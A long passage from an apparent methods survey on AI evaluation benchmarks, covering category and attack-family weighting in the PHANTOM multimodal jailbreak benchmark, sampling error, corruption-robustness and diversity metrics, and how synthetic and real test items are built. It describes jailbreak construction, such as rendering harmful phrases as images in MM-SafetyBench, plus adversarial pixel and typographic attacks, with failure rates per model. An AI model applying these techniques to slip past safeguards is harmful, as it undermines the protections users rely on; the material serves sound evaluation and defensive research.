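| Safety and physical harm | 877 | 140 | 68.6% | 41.4% |
| Criminal and economic risks | 1,017 | 100 | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 725 | 140 | 89.3% | 87.9% |
| Information and political manipulation | 534 | 120 | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Content and cultural safety | 537 | 80 | 67.5% | 63.8% |
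| Intellectual property | 304 | 80 | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Decision and cognitive risks | 1,593 | 160 | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| Child safety | 747 | 100 | 74.0% | 60.0% |
| **Total, weighted by test items** | | | **71.4%** | **70.8%** |
| **Total, equal weights** | | | **70.5%** | **71.2%** |
| **Total, weighted by seed intents** | | | **70.7%** | **70.4%** |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks slightly safer than GPT-5.5 when categories are weighted by their number of test items, and slightly less safe when they are weighted equally. Both gaps are under one point, with a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the overall result is a tie. The differences within categories are much larger. GPT-5.5's failure rate was 27 points higher on physical harm (roughly ±11) and 28 points lower on privacy (roughly ±12). In a benchmark with only these two categories, GPT-5.5 would come out ahead unless physical harm had more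 than about 51% of the weight.

Equal weights depend on how the categories are divided, so splitting one category into two would double its influence. PHANTOM's item weights have the same problem among subcategories, because medical advice and health misguidance are listed separately and contribute 20 items each. The number of seed intents mainly reflects what earlier benchmarks happened to contain.

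The right category weights depend on the purpose of the evaluation. To estimate how often a deployed model would fail, an evaluator should weight each category by how often users are likely to make such requests. To estimate the harm from those failures, the evaluator should also weight by severity. Request frequency and severity are usually not known precisely, so benchmark designers should publish the failure rate for each category and let readers apply their own weights.

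### Differences between attack families

The choice of attack families can change a score even more than the choice of harm categories. This table shows five models' failure rates on each PHANTOM attack family. The last two columns are averages calculated from these rates, one weighting all families equally and the other weighting each family by its share of the 47,524 released items.

| Model | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC ATTACK | CSDJ | Equal weights | Release weights |
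|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 37.8% | 84.6% | 71.4% | 83.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 52.6% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 66.2% | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 56.2% | 70.8% | 77.8% | 44.3% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 32.6% | 2.8% | 63.5% | 74.8% | 43.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.0% | 27.4% | 96.1% | 18.9% | 51.4% | 43.1% | 49.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 2.8% of MML items and 74.8% of CSDJ items, so a benchmark with only one of these families would make it look either very safe or very unsafe. GPT-5.5 failed more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro in four families, but on IDEATOR its failure rate was 15 percentage points lower. Compared with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7 had a failure rate 53 points lower on MML but 36 points higher on BAP.

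The weighting reverses the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, this time by more than sampling error alone would explain. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lower failure rate by 3.2 points with equal weights (±1.7 if items are independent), but Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lower rate by 2.0 points (±1.8) with release weights. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on IDEATOR, which has only 1,889 items, or 4% of the release, compared with 13,283 for MML. Gemma-4-26B goes from the lowest failure rate of the five with equal weights to the second highest with release weights.

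Categories and families also interact. On MML items, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 0.9% in the privacy category and 93.7% in decision and cognitive risks, so its average of 43.4% describes neither category well. Most models had no such pattern on MML, so a designer could not have predicted it from the average difficulty of each category. The published percentages also imply that Gemini answered 1,185 MML items instead of the stated 1,100, including 113 on privacy, of which it failed one. Claude Opus 4.7's rates fit 1,100, so the two models apparently received different sets, but the extra items are far too few to explain differences this large.

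These rates also depend on the judge, an automated classifier called Abel-24-HarmClassifier. Gallivanone and colleagues did not check the responses by hand, and they warn against treating the results as ground truth. They point out that current models seldom comply fully with a harmful request and more often give a long answer with some harmful content, which is harder to classify. A model that tries to answer every request may therefore have a higher measured rate than one that refuses outright.

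Some commercial models returned empty responses, probably because of a content filter outside the model, and the researchers counted these as safe. This happened most often with the Claude models and least often with the GPT models, so part of the gap between them may reflect filters that another deployment would not have. The judge's error rates could also differ between categories. For instance, harmful legal advice may be harder to tell from ordinary advice than malicious code is from ordinary code. Without human labels in each category, researchers cannot separate the model's weaknesses from the judge's errors.

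### Dividing a fixed number of items

More categories mean fewer items in each. With a budget of 1,100 items and a failure rate of 40%, the margins of error are:

| What the evaluator estimates | Items per estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rate | 1,100 | ±3 points |
| 10 categories | 110 | ±9 points |
| 10 categories in each of 5 attack families | 22 | ±20 points |
| 55 subcategories | 20 | ±21 points |

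With 20 items per subcategory, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about ±30 points if their errors are unrelated. PHANTOM's 20 items ensure that every subcategory contributes to the total, but they are too few to report a rate for each one.

Small categories also produce misleading extremes. If a model's true failure rate were 40% in all 55 subcategories, chance alone would typically produce measured rates ranging from about 15% to about 65%. With 10 categories of 110 items each, the range would typically be 33% to 47%. Some category will always look weakest, so evaluators should retest it on new items before drawing conclusions from it.

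Fixing the number of items in each category in advance is called stratification. The variance of a stratified total is:

variance = Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

where n_h is the number of items in category h. If each category's share of the items equals its weight, the formula simplifies to:

variance = [p(1 − p) − Σ W_h(p_h − p)²]/n

p is the overall failure rate and n is the total number of items. The first term is the variance of a simple random sample. The second measures how far the category rates are from p. Stratification removes that part of the variance because it fixes the number of items in each category.

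The benefit of stratifying by category depends on how much the categories' rates differ. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on MML, stratification reduces the margin of error from ±2.8 to ±1.8 points, which would otherwise require a sample more than twice as large. For GPT-5.5 on FC ATTACK, where the category rates are closer together, it lowers the variance by only about 5%. Stratification reduces the margin for the overall rate but not for individual categories.

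A designer can reduce the variance further by taking more items from categories with uncertain outcomes. The variance is lowest when n_h is proportional to W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)). For two equally weighted categories with expected failure rates of 5% and 50%, this means about 334 and 766 of the 1,100 items. The margin of error falls only from ±2.3 to ±2.1 points, and the best allocation for one model may be wrong for the next, so equal or proportional numbers are usually better for a benchmark that will test many models.

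### How the choice of image corruptions favours some models

Designers of corruption benchmarks face the same choice when they decide which kinds of noise, blur or distortion to include. Researchers studying image classifiers raised the problem several years ago. Many of their studies used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ordinary photographs at five strengths each. Developers often try to make models robust through data augmentation, which means training them on randomly altered images. They leave out the exact test corruptions to keep the test fair.

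Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is not enough. Overlaying shifted copies of an image, for example, looks much like motion blur, and models trained on such images did better on motion blur without ever having seen it. To measure the similarity, the researchers represented each alteration t by the average change it causes in a neural network's internal features F:

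f(t) = average over images x of [F(t(x)) − F(x)]

The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then the smallest distance from the corruption's average f to that of any alteration in a large sample from the training method. Only the closest alteration counts, because a model can learn from alterations that appear rarely in training. Mintun and colleagues tested 512 combinations of nine simple alterations on small images. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the model's error rate was above 0.6.

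They then built a second benchmark from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They made 30 new ones and chose the 10 that differed most, adjusting the strengths so that a model with standard training found both sets about equally hard. The error rates of ResNet-50 models were:

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
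| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to parts of the training images, beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lost to it by 0.9 points on the new set. Most of its apparent robustness was specific to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Results on the new set also depend on which corruptions it includes. If two of its ten corruptions were removed, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard training.

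A benchmark that includes similar corruptions has a related problem, because it counts the same weakness several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, noted that designers had no objective way to tell whether a benchmark covered a wide range of independent corruptions. They proposed a score for how much two corruptions overlap. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) explains that the score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when training on either corruption makes a model more robust to the other.

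Suppose a benchmark has ten corruptions, three of which are types of noise that overlap almost completely. A defence that reduces errors on noise by 12 points and changes nothing else would improve the average by 3.6 points. If the designer kept only one type of noise, the improvement would be 1.5 points. The overlap score detects this repetition from models' behaviour, so it can also catch overlap between corruptions that look different to a person. It requires training models on each corruption, which is practical for small classifiers but takes a great deal of compute for large generative models.

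The 2026 benchmark *VLM-RobustBench* shows that the list of corruptions also matters for vision-language models. Its main comparison tests nine openly available generative models on 869 questions from MMBench, a general benchmark, under each of the 133 settings. Ten changes of colour or tone, at three strengths each, account for 30 of these settings, while the only two types of digital degradation, JPEG compression and pixelation, account for six.

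Many changes in appearance had little effect on the models' accuracy, but changes in spatial structure lowered it more. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, while weak glass blur, which displaces nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1 and turning the image upside down lowered it by 10.3. The largest drop for any model was 33.9 points. Adding more colour changes to the benchmark would make most models look more robust, and adding more spatial distortions would make them look less robust.

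The list can also favour one model family over another. Strong shot noise, a kind of random grain, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1. Strong pixelation lowered the InternVL models' scores by 13.0 points and Qwen's by 6.1. *VLM-RobustBench* contains four types of noise and one of pixelation. If Gemma is also weak on the other three types of noise, this mix will lower its score more than a list with one type of noise and one of pixelation would.

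Even with a fixed list, the averaging method determines the weights. One summary score in *VLM-RobustBench* averages over all 133 settings, so a vertical flip, which has only one strength, has a weight of 0.75%. Another averages over the 49 types, which gives the flip a weight of 2.0%. Scores based on the worst results can produce yet another ranking. Molmo2-8B had the largest single drop of the nine models but lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in only six settings. InternVL3.5-4B had a smaller maximum drop (30.5 points) but lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 13 settings. Which of them is more robust depends on whether a user is more concerned about one very bad condition or many moderately bad ones.

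In their 2026 audit, Jia and colleagues tested robustness to unusual content as well as misleading text. They used RTA-100, ImageNet-A, ImageNet photographs with misleading digital text, and 1,000 generated pictures of ten kinds of animals. To make the animal pictures, they searched for descriptions, such as unusual combinations of weather, colour and activity, that would lead a classifier to the wrong animal. The CLIP models scored 38.25% on these pictures. SigLIP2 models did best overall in classification, marking objects in an image and answering questions about it.

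The low scores of the "robust CLIP" models partly reflect the audit's mix, which has none of the small pixel changes they were trained to withstand. A benchmark of pixel changes could easily have ranked them above ordinary CLIP. Item selection also affects the comparison. The filter for ImageNet-A used ResNet-50, and the search for animal pictures targeted a particular classifier. Models that resemble the ones used for selection are likely to score lower on these items than models that make different mistakes. The audit is therefore limited evidence for a general ranking of models.

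### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure of diversity is category coverage, the share of planned categories that contain at least one item. It is easy to calculate and shows which planned categories are empty, but not which categories are missing from the plan. A benchmark with items in all 50 of OmniSafeBench's subcategories would have had 100% coverage without any items on child safety. Coverage also doesn't measure how many items a category has or how much they differ, so twenty versions of one phishing request count the same as twenty different requests.

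A common way to measure diversity within a category is to average the embedding distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) over all pairs of items. This average can be higher for a repetitive set than for a varied one. A set of 100 items containing 50 copies each of two unrelated requests would have an average distance of about 0.5, while a set of 100 different requests, each with a similarity of 0.6 to every other, would average only 0.4.

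Counting near-duplicates avoids this problem. Gallivanone and colleagues grouped the text prompts of the BAP and IDEATOR attacks by similarity and counted every prompt after the first in each group as redundant:

redundancy = Σ(group size − 1)/number of prompts

At a similarity threshold of 90%, redundancy was 0.4% among the prompts generated against Qwen3-VL-30B and 12.6% among those for Qwen3.5-27B. MML was left out because its prompts share a template and most of the harmful content is in the image, so a text comparison would give similarities close to 100% for items with entirely different requests.

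Image embeddings could fill that gap, but they have limits too. Jia and colleagues found that misleading text draws CLIP's attention away from the object. A CLIP embedding might therefore group typographic items by their words and miss differences between the objects. Designers should use the labels they already have to measure the spread of objects and words separately.

None of these measures shows whether the variety of items exposes a variety of failures. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, a method for building text-only jailbreak benchmarks from existing attacks, use two measures based on seed intents. Coverage is the share of seed intents with at least one item in the benchmark. Versatility is the share of all seed intents for which at least one item makes a given model fail, averaged over the models:

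versatility = average over models of (seed intents with at least one failure/all seed intents)

Coverage and versatility can differ widely. HarmBench, the source of the 200 seed intents, covered every intent (100% coverage) but had only 18.4% versatility across ten models. It contains harmful requests in their plain form, which most of the models usually refused, so we can learn little from it about how attacks would change the results.

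Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues also compared ways of choosing 500 items from a larger pool of attacks. One method took the items that had succeeded against the most development models, a small group of models used only for building the benchmark. Another went through the seed intents in turn and took the most successful remaining item for each. The results on other models were:

| Selection method | Attack success rate | Coverage | Versatility | Model pairs told apart |
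|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful items overall | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 71.1% |
| Most successful items per seed intent | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% | 84.4% |

The last column is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Choosing the most successful items overall left out 45 of the 200 intents, presumably the ones hardest to turn into a successful attack. It also made models harder to tell apart, because nearly all of them failed on most items. Versatility cannot exceed coverage, which explains most of the difference in versatility between the two methods. In the average model, about 86% of the intents covered by one method and 85% of those covered by the other led to at least one failure.

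Versatility depends on both the diversity of the benchmark and the weakness of the models, so it would fall if developers made their models safer, even if the items stayed the same. It also counts an intent with one failure in ten attempts the same as one with ten in ten. More attempts therefore raise it, and so do the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of safe responses, a model that never fails still has a 41% chance of at least one apparent failure on an intent with five items. Versatility can be compared fairly only between benchmarks that have similar numbers of items per intent and were tested on the same models with the same judge.

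## How synthetic test items are made, and where they go wrong

A designer who has chosen a benchmark's categories still has to fill them with items. Photographing scenes is slow, so many benchmarks rely on synthetic items, whose image or attack comes from software. There are four main ways to make them:

| Method | Input | What the software does | Output | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlay | A photograph and a misleading word | Writes the word on the image | The photograph with printed text | Uniform text that may cover the object |
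| Image generator | A written description, often from a language model | Draws a matching picture | A new image, with the description as its label | The picture does not match the description |
| 3D rendering | Digital objects and backgrounds | Arranges and renders a scene | An image with every setting on record | Unrealistic look, few distinct objects |
| Optimised pixel changes | A photograph and a target model | Searches for small changes that cause errors | An almost identical photograph | Often works only on the target model |

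### Text overlay

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) made ImageNet-T from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they picked a wrong class at random and added its name in a single font, using eight randomly chosen positions. The original class is still the correct answer, so nobody has to label the new images.

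Choosing words at random makes some items harder than others for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. In the published examples, an image of a goldfinch carries the word "lorikeet", which is also a bird, and an image of a brambling carries "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The word "agaric" may have little effect on a model if it was rare in the training data.

The added text can also hide part of the object, so accuracy may be lower on ImageNet-T than on the original photographs because of the word's meaning, the hidden pixels, or both. Ordinary image classifiers are a rough control because they never learned to match images with captions. CLIP models did much worse than these classifiers, with an average drop of 34.7%, so hidden pixels are unlikely to be the main cause. Meaningless strings of letters in the same positions would be a stricter control.

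SynthSCAM mostly avoids this problem because the text stays on the sticky note. Westerhoff and colleagues call its use of a single font (Roboto) a deliberate simplification, since earlier synthetic datasets had already varied the position, opacity and colour of the text.

Using a single font limits what either dataset can show. With 50,000 images, ImageNet-T has a margin of error of only about ±0.4 points at 50% accuracy, but this applies only to text in that font. The dataset can't be used to estimate how much accuracy varies between fonts.

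### Image generators

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 draw a picture from a written description, or prompt. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, used Stable Diffusion for part of a jailbreak benchmark, which later became one of PHANTOM's sources. They built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote questions that a model should not answer, for 13 scenarios based on providers' usage policies. Liu and colleagues removed repeats and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely, which left 1,680.
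2. They extracted the key phrase of each question.
3. They turned each phrase into three images: a Stable Diffusion picture, black text on a white background, and the two combined.
4. They reworded the question to refer to the image instead of containing the phrase. This is meant to prevent visual leakage, where the text gives away what only the image should show.

Three images for each question make 5,040 image-text pairs. The next table gives the failure rates of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two rows are averages calculated from the rates published for each scenario.

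| Scenarios | No image | Generated picture | Text as image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on harmful acts, such as fraud | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 on politics and professional advice | 88.4% | 92.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| All 13 | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |

The generated pictures added less than five points to the failure rate, while plain text in an image added 44 points in the scenarios on harmful acts. The other five scenarios contain 708 of the 1,680 questions, but the model failed on most of these questions without an image, so they can show little about attacks. It failed so often partly because the scoring rule counts political opinions as unsafe, as well as legal, financial or health advice without a disclaimer and a risk warning.

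In the malware scenario, the failure rate was lower with a generated picture (20.5%) than with no image (26.3%). Malware has no typical appearance, so Stable Diffusion may have drawn something unrecognisable, and a model that can't tell what a question is about can't give a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues also describe models that seemed safe because they misread the image. The comparison is only approximate, because 44 questions asked once each can't produce a rate of 26.3%.

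*DiffuSyn Bench* (Zhou and Hong, 2024) tests whether a model notices something absurd in a picture, such as a medieval knight using a laptop in an office. To make each picture, a program picks a random topic, one instance of GPT-4 writes a scene, another invents an error, and a third merges the two into a prompt. A language model then checks whether an image generator can probably draw the scene, and DALL-E 3 draws it. After a manual review, 848 pairs remained.

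With this procedure, 5.8% of the images failed, compared with 28.1% when a single GPT-4 wrote the prompts. The scenes were also more varied. Kitchens, living rooms and offices together made up over 90% of the single-writer set, but each made up no more than 5% of the new one. However, the feasibility check limits the benchmark to errors that DALL-E 3 can draw. It removes prompts that generators handle badly, and Zhou and Hong give the example of a tree whose shadow points towards the sun.

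*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used short fixed prompts instead. They combined 113 kinds of objects with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, for example a backpack in a wheat field. A CLIP model recognised 94% to 96% of the objects that Stable Diffusion generated, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet photographs. The generated images were too easy for a useful test, so Zhang and colleagues kept only those that four models all got wrong. After human checks, 4,835 images remained. CLIP ViT-B/16, which was not one of the four, scored 21.9% on them.

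This low score results mainly from the selection. When Zhang and colleagues selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, the same model scored 11.1%. ImageNet-D is therefore useful for finding weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often CLIP fails on unusual backgrounds or materials. LLaVA chose between two labels, as in SCAM, so its score of 49.7% is about what random guessing would give.

Keeping only difficult images also concentrates labelling errors, because a model nearly always "fails" when the picture shows the wrong object. Suppose 2% of 60,000 generated images show the wrong object, and the selection keeps 90% of these but only 5% of the correct ones. The benchmark would then contain 2,940 correct images and 1,080 wrong ones, or 27% of the total. People therefore need to check the images after the selection, as they did for ImageNet-D. Crowd workers reached 91% agreement on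 a sample of the final images, so wrong labels probably explain only a small part of the failures.

### Rendered 3D scenes

*PUG* (2023), a family of datasets from researchers at Meta and two partner institutions, contains images rendered in the Unreal Engine, software for making video games. The designer collects digital objects and backgrounds, and a short program sets the size, texture, lighting and camera angle. Rendering an image takes about one second on one graphics processor.

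One of the datasets, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations, for a total of 215,040 images. If a model recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must be the cause. In ordinary photographs, the animal, its pose and the lighting would usually differ as well.

PUG: ImageNet changes one factor at a time, so it needs only 122 images for each of its 724 objects, or 88,328 in total. Combining all its backgrounds, sizes, textures, orientations and light levels would take about nine million images per object. However, this design cannot show whether two changes, such as a small object in poor light, lower accuracy more together than either does alone.

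Rendering gives control over a scene but does not make it realistic. The largest CLIP model tested on PUG: ImageNet scored 72.8% on ImageNet photographs but 50.6% on rendered objects of different sizes. Some of this drop may come from the look of the rendering rather than the change in size. To isolate the effect of size, an evaluator should compare rendered images with each other. When the lighting varied, none of the 11 models scored above 19.1%. Some of those images may also be too dark for people, which an evaluator could check with a human baseline.

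The number of images can also be misleading. PUG: Animals has 3,072 images of each animal. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 between images of the same animal, the dataset's effective sample size for conclusions about animals in general would be only about 1,400.

Even when the settings are exact, the picture may not show what the designer intended. *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (2026) covers pairs of web page images made by having a language model edit the page's code and describe the change. The most common fault was that the edit and description were correct but the intended change wasn't visible in the images. In other cases, the language model failed to make the edit or described it wrongly. Reviewers saw only the two images and the description, which is the right way to check because the tested model doesn't see the code either.

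### Optimised pixel changes

An algorithm changes each photograph too slightly for people to notice, so the photograph keeps its original label. Wang and colleagues ran ten attacks of this kind on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8/255.

The results depended on how much access the algorithm had to the model. CLIP ViT-B/16 normally scores 66.9% on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell to 0% under the strongest attacks with full access to the model, and to about 43% under attacks that could only query it. Images optimised against a substitute model hardly transferred, leaving accuracy at 63% to 65%. An attack success rate for such items means little unless the designer states which model the algorithm targeted.

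Saving the images can undo the attack. An ordinary image file stores pixel values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding to the nearest step removes any change smaller than about 0.002. For an attacker with full access to the model, the smallest change that fooled a CLIP ResNet-50 was typically between 0.0002 and 0.001. Designers who publish a fixed set of images therefore need to measure the failure rate on the saved files, not on the algorithm's direct output.

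### What designers gain from synthetic items

The clearest advantage of synthetic images is volume. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects with controlled backgrounds, required 5,982 workers. Rendering about 200,000 images for PUG took roughly an hour on 64 graphics processors. Designers can also fill gaps in a planned set of categories without finding a real example of every combination.

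Synthetic images also let designers test rare or dangerous situations. Developers of self-driving cars already use simulators for this, since nobody can responsibly stage many near-collisions. For overlays and rendered scenes, the labels come from the production process. Labels taken from an image generator's prompt are less reliable, because the image may not match what the designer requested.

Synthetic images only partly protect privacy and prevent overlap with training data. A rendered room contains no one's personal belongings, but *PUG* points out that image generators can reproduce pictures from their own training data. New images are less likely than web photographs to have been in a tested model's training data, and Wang and colleagues found that such overlap could explain part of CLIP's apparent robustness on natural photographs. ImageNet-T offers less protection against overlap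 because only its text is new, and its photographs have been public for years.

### Images that do not match their prompts

*Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recent image generators draw the requested number of things, such as six drawers on a dresser. People checked 1,140 images from each of three generators. Qwen-Image met the request in 92.0% of images, Z-Image in 71.3% and FLUX.2-dev in 66.6%. If a benchmark used the requested number as the correct answer without checking the images, between 8% and 33% of its items would be wrong or impossible to score, depending on the generator.

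These errors varied by subject. Only 15.6% of FLUX.2-dev's traffic-light images were clear enough to count by the study's rules, compared with over 98% for each of the other six subjects. Averaging the error rate across subjects could therefore hide an unusable category.

Counting is a demanding test, but other checks also found many errors. *VisionFoundry* (2026), which concerns synthetic training data, reports a manual audit of 140 items that had gone through an automatic filter:

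| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct item | 99 | 10 |
| Wrong item | 1 | 30 |

Before filtering, 31 of the 140 items (22%) were wrong. Afterwards only one in 100 was, although the exact 95% interval for this rate runs up to 5.4%. A common measure of agreement between a filter and a person is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

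The filter and the auditors agreed on 129 of 140 items, or 92.1%. Given how often each of them accepted items, they would have agreed on 61.9% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.921 − 0.619)/(1 − 0.619), or 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The filter also rejected 10 of the 109 correct items. This could be a serious loss for a robustness benchmark because, if the filter is a vision-language model, the correct images it misreads may be the ones that would expose weaknesses in other models.

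Automatic filters do not always work this well. Li and colleagues tested vision-language models as checkers and found two whose overall pass rates were within three points of the human rate. One had a kappa of 0.76, but the other had a kappa of only 0.28. Its pass rate was still close to the human rate because it wrongly accepted nearly as many images as it wrongly rejected. In another test, a smaller checker ranked FLUX.2-dev above Z-Image under all four sets of instructions, although people ranked Z-Image higher. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, counted the leaflets correctly in only 59.9% of the usable clover images.

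In a synthetic test item, the question or answer can be wrong as well as the picture. For *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), three of the researchers rated 200 machine-made items on a scale from 1 to 3. In the fully synthetic items, the picture matched the prompt less well (2.66) than the question and answer did (2.84). Answers were about as correct for synthetic images (2.81) as for real ones (2.75), so using real photographs would not have removed all the errors.

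### Repetitive templates and traces of the generator

A large set of prompts written by a language model can be much less varied than its size suggests, as with the kitchens and offices in DiffuSyn Bench. Zhou and Hong still found many repeated ideas, such as traffic lights in kitchens, after raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random. Drawing topics from a list written in advance works better because the designer can control how often each one appears.

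Generated images may also share a style that a model can detect. Zhou and Hong asked people and five vision-language models to tell AI-generated pictures from human-made ones. People were right 88% of the time and the best model 66%. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A model could also be sensitive to a generator's style even if it can't identify that style when asked.

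Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence when they further trained a small classifier on about 111,000 generated images that were easy for other models. Its accuracy rose by 19.3 points on ImageNet-D but by only 4.6 on the real photographs in ObjectNet. Training on the same number of additional ImageNet photographs instead raised the scores by 1.8 and 3.3 points, respectively. The generated images helped the classifier recognize objects more generally, but much of the gain on ImageNet-D probably came from training on other Stable Diffusion images or on images made with similar prompts. A model trained on images from the same generator as the benchmark could therefore look more robust than it is.

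*SynCred-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated visual misinformation, excludes images with visible generator marks, obvious traces of generation or collapsed layouts. It also includes a matched set of real images, such as receipts and screenshots, to measure false alarms. Without such a set, a model that flagged every image as misinformation would get a perfect score. Manual checks can't remove traces that people don't notice, so it is also sensible to use several generators and report a score for each.

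### Requests that the generator refuses

Developers train many language models and image generators to refuse harmful requests, so a synthetic jailbreak benchmark built with them may lack the most severe items. Liu and colleagues give no figure for refusals during the construction of MM-SafetyBench. They deliberately excluded child sexual abuse, a category that PHANTOM later added.

The total score may barely change when a generator refuses to write some of the test items. In an invented example, a designer plans 1,000 requests, 200 of them severe. The generator produces half of the severe ones and 95% of the others, which leaves 860 requests, 100 of them severe. If the tested model fails on 10% of severe requests and 40% of the rest, its measured failure rate is 36.5% instead of 34%, even though half the evidence on the most serious harms is missing. Designers should record refusals by category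 and have people write the missing items where this is legal and safe.

### One model family as writer, filter and judge

In MM-SafetyBench, GPT-4 wrote the questions, helped filter them and judged the responses. The filter removed every question that GPT-4 answered precisely. Some of these were probably harmless, but others may have been harmful questions that GPT-4 should have refused. The benchmark therefore probably understates how often GPT-4 fails on plain questions. This did not distort the original comparison, which covered 12 other models, but it matters for tests of GPT-4 or closely related models.

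Studies of text benchmarks suggest that such biases can be large. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks created by a language model favour that model, mainly in tests of machine translation. Writing the test inputs and judging the answers each introduced a bias, and together they increased it enough for each model to rank itself first. Instructions to vary the inputs did not prevent this, because each model's writing style still made its texts similar.

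The bias varies between models. According to *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Silencer* (2025) reports that some models did worse than expected on machine-made benchmarks. All three studies are about language models, so the size of the effect on image-text benchmarks is uncertain.

DiffuSyn Bench may favor GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, because GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's prompts and scored the responses. GPT-4V came first on all three types of error. Zhou and Hong also made a set with human-written prompts and found no significant difference in scores, which makes a strong bias from the prompts less likely. But if GPT-4 scored those responses too, the comparison can't rule out bias in the scoring.

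An evaluator can measure writing bias by comparing a model with others on items from different writers. *Silencer* uses reference models this way because some benchmarks are harder than others. Suppose model A fails on 20% of the items it wrote and 30% of those another model wrote, while the reference models fail on 40% and 42%. Model A does 10 points better on its own items, but the reference models also do 2 points better on them, so the estimated writing bias is 8 points. The same judge should score all the responses, preferably one from a model family that isn't being compared.

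## How real-world test items are collected

Real-world items avoid some faults of synthetic ones, such as pictures that don't match their prompts. However, researchers use the word "real" for three kinds of items that provide different evidence:

| Kind | What is real about it | Example | What the designer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged photograph | The scene, the camera and the writing | SCAM | The object, the word and its position |
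| Found image | The image, which someone made for another purpose | Frames from home videos | Which images to keep |
| Human-written attack | A person's effort to make a model fail | Questions written to fool a model | The target model and the rules |

A test item may be real in one respect and synthetic in another. If a person attacks a model with a picture they edited on a computer, the attacker is real but the picture is synthetic. MemeSafetyBench combines existing memes with instructions generated by software.

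### SCAM's staged photographs

Westerhoff and colleagues collected SCAM in four steps:

1. Nine contributors, each with a different smartphone, photographed objects indoors and outdoors. They worked in homes, shops and traffic settings, with varying light and camera angles.
2. For each photograph, they wrote an unrelated English word on a single sticky note and put it next to the object. Some of the "words" are phrases, such as "no left turn".
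3. Volunteers labelled the object, the word and the percentage of the image that the note covers.
4. The team padded each image with blank space and shrank it to 512 × 512 pixels.

CLIP's standard preparation crops an image to its central square, which could cut off a note near the edge. Padding prevents this but makes everything in the photograph smaller. In a 4:3 photograph, each object and word has 75% of the width and height it would have after cropping, and about 44% fewer pixels. The reduction in size doesn't affect comparisons between SCAM and NoSCAM, which have the same padding, but it could affect comparisons with other datasets.

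Six of the seven researchers who wrote the paper took and labelled photographs, and they thank three other people for the same work, which would account for all nine contributors. The contributors knew what the dataset was for and probably made sure that the words were readable. All of their institutions are in Berlin, so the homes and shops may be less varied than the number of objects suggests.

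SCAM also has no printed signs, labels or screens, and Westerhoff and colleagues name its restriction to English as a limitation. They chose sticky notes because these are common in offices, classrooms and shops and easy for others to reproduce. Testing a model with a handwritten "no left turn" sticky note can show whether the phrase distracts it, but not how a self-driving car would respond to a convincing fake road sign.

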